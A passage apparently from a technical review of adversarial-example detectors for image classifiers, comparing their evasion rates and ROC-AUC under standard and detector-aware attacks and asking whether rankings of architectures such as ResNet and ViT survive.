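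| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | ℓ2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Log-odds noise test | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

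The noise test is one of the two that pass, but only if the calculation uses its results against an informed attacker. With ordinary PGD on the WideResNet, the classifier had an error of 3.8 percent, and the noise test had a false positive rate of 0.2 percent and missed 0.9 percent of attacks. Those figures imply 95 percent accuracy at 4/255, well above the 79 percent that the best classifier achieved. Passing does not prove robustness, since the logit mimicry attack later evaded the noise test almost completely with the same budget of 8/255.

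The theorem also limits how much an architecture can help, because any architecture that made attacks much easier to detect would also make robust classification possible at a similar level. If a particular transformer made 90 percent of images safe against every attack within 8/255, the transformer and its detector could be turned into a slow classifier with 90 percent robust accuracy at 4/255. If the implied accuracy is implausibly high for two networks, the attacks on both were probably too weak, and the difference between their results is poor evidence about which would resist a stronger attack.

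Many comparisons of architectures report only ROC-AUC or F1, so they cannot be checked this way. Tramèr excluded detectors described by a single ROC-AUC value for the same reason, and encourages researchers to report robust accuracy with detection directly.

### Recent detectors under informed attack

Two detectors from GraphRectify's developers were tested in 2026 against attacks designed with knowledge of the detector. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) left a ResNet-18 classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the verifier, to recover the correct labels of images designed to fool both networks. The system flags an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's label. They also tested four simpler detectors, each against an attack aimed at its own score. The table gives the results for PGD with ε = 8/255. Evasion is the share of successful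 adversarial examples that the detector accepted at a false positive rate of about 5 percent.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 ROC-AUC | CIFAR-10 evasion | STL-10 ROC-AUC | STL-10 evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.791 | 57% | 0.799 | 51% |
| Top probability | 0.027 | 99% | 0.016 | 100% |
| Energy (computed from all logits) | 0.019 | 99% | 0.012 | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.006 | 100% | 0.118 | 100% |
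| Logistic regression on activations | 0.030 | 98% | 0.370 | 100% |

The verifier did far better than the alternatives, but it still missed more than half of the attacks. Tramèr calculated that its CIFAR-10 results imply a robust accuracy of about 30 percent. The claim is believable because this is well below the 79 percent in the table above. Most of the benefit came from training against informed attacks. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, removing that training lowered ROC-AUC from 0.817 to 0.010.

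Differences in ROC-AUC can be misleading when detectors fail this badly. On STL-10, logistic regression had a ROC-AUC of 0.370 and Mahalanobis distance 0.118, yet attackers evaded both almost every time. A similar difference between two architectures would not matter in practice.

The verifier was much weaker against a Carlini-Wagner attack with an ℓ2 limit of 3.0, which evaded it 96 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 38 percent on STL-10. Image size may explain part of this difference. If the images keep their original size, a perturbation of length 3.0 typically changes each value by about 14/255 in a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, but by only about 5/255 in a 96×96 STL-10 image.

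Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested a detector for CLIP-style models. They trained a small network on summaries of the similarities between an image and 70 general text prompts, including how much the similarities change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. They compared three backbones under standard attacks but used only ViT-B/16 for detector-aware attacks. The table gives ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10. The flow attack bends the image instead of changing pixel values separately.

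| Attack | ViT-B/16, standard | ViT-B/32, standard | ConvNeXt, standard | ViT-B/16, detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.990 | 0.824 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.996 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.786 |
| Flow | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.769 |

Under standard attacks, ROC-AUC differed by at most 0.023 between backbones. In the detector-aware test, ROC-AUC on ViT-B/16 was 0.16 to 0.23 lower. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but a drop that large means the backbones could easily rank differently when the attacker knows the detector.

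Detector-aware attacks also vary in strength. A Mahalanobis detector on ViT-B/16 kept a ROC-AUC of 0.741 against detector-aware PGD on CIFAR-10, whereas the one on ResNet-18 in *Learning to Verify* fell to 0.006. The transformer may have been easier to protect, but the detectors and attacks also differed. The gap is large enough to suggest that the attack on the transformer was weaker.

### Whether rankings of architectures survive

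To find out whether detector-aware attacks change a ranking of networks, an experimenter has to test the same detector on those networks with both standard and detector-aware attacks. Most of the rankings in earlier sections come from standard attacks alone, including U-CAN's order of ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and the gap Zhou and colleagues found between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used detector-aware attacks on three networks in the GraphRectify experiments but ran no standard attacks for comparison.

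*Learning to Verify* included a DenseNet-121 as well as ResNet-18, but only with one random seed and mainly to compare two versions of the verifier. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) tested one detector on VGG-19 and ResNet-18 against an unusually powerful attacker, who could alter the networks' internal activations as well as the image. The detector was vulnerable on both networks, with a ROC-AUC of 0 in some cases, so the results don't show which network makes adversarial examples easier to detect.

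None of these studies shows that architectures keep the same detectability ranking when the attacker knows about the detector. The log-odds noise test provides the clearest direct comparison, and the ranking of its three CIFAR-10 networks reversed when the attacker knew about the test. Those networks also differed in accuracy, and one reversal does not show that rankings usually change.
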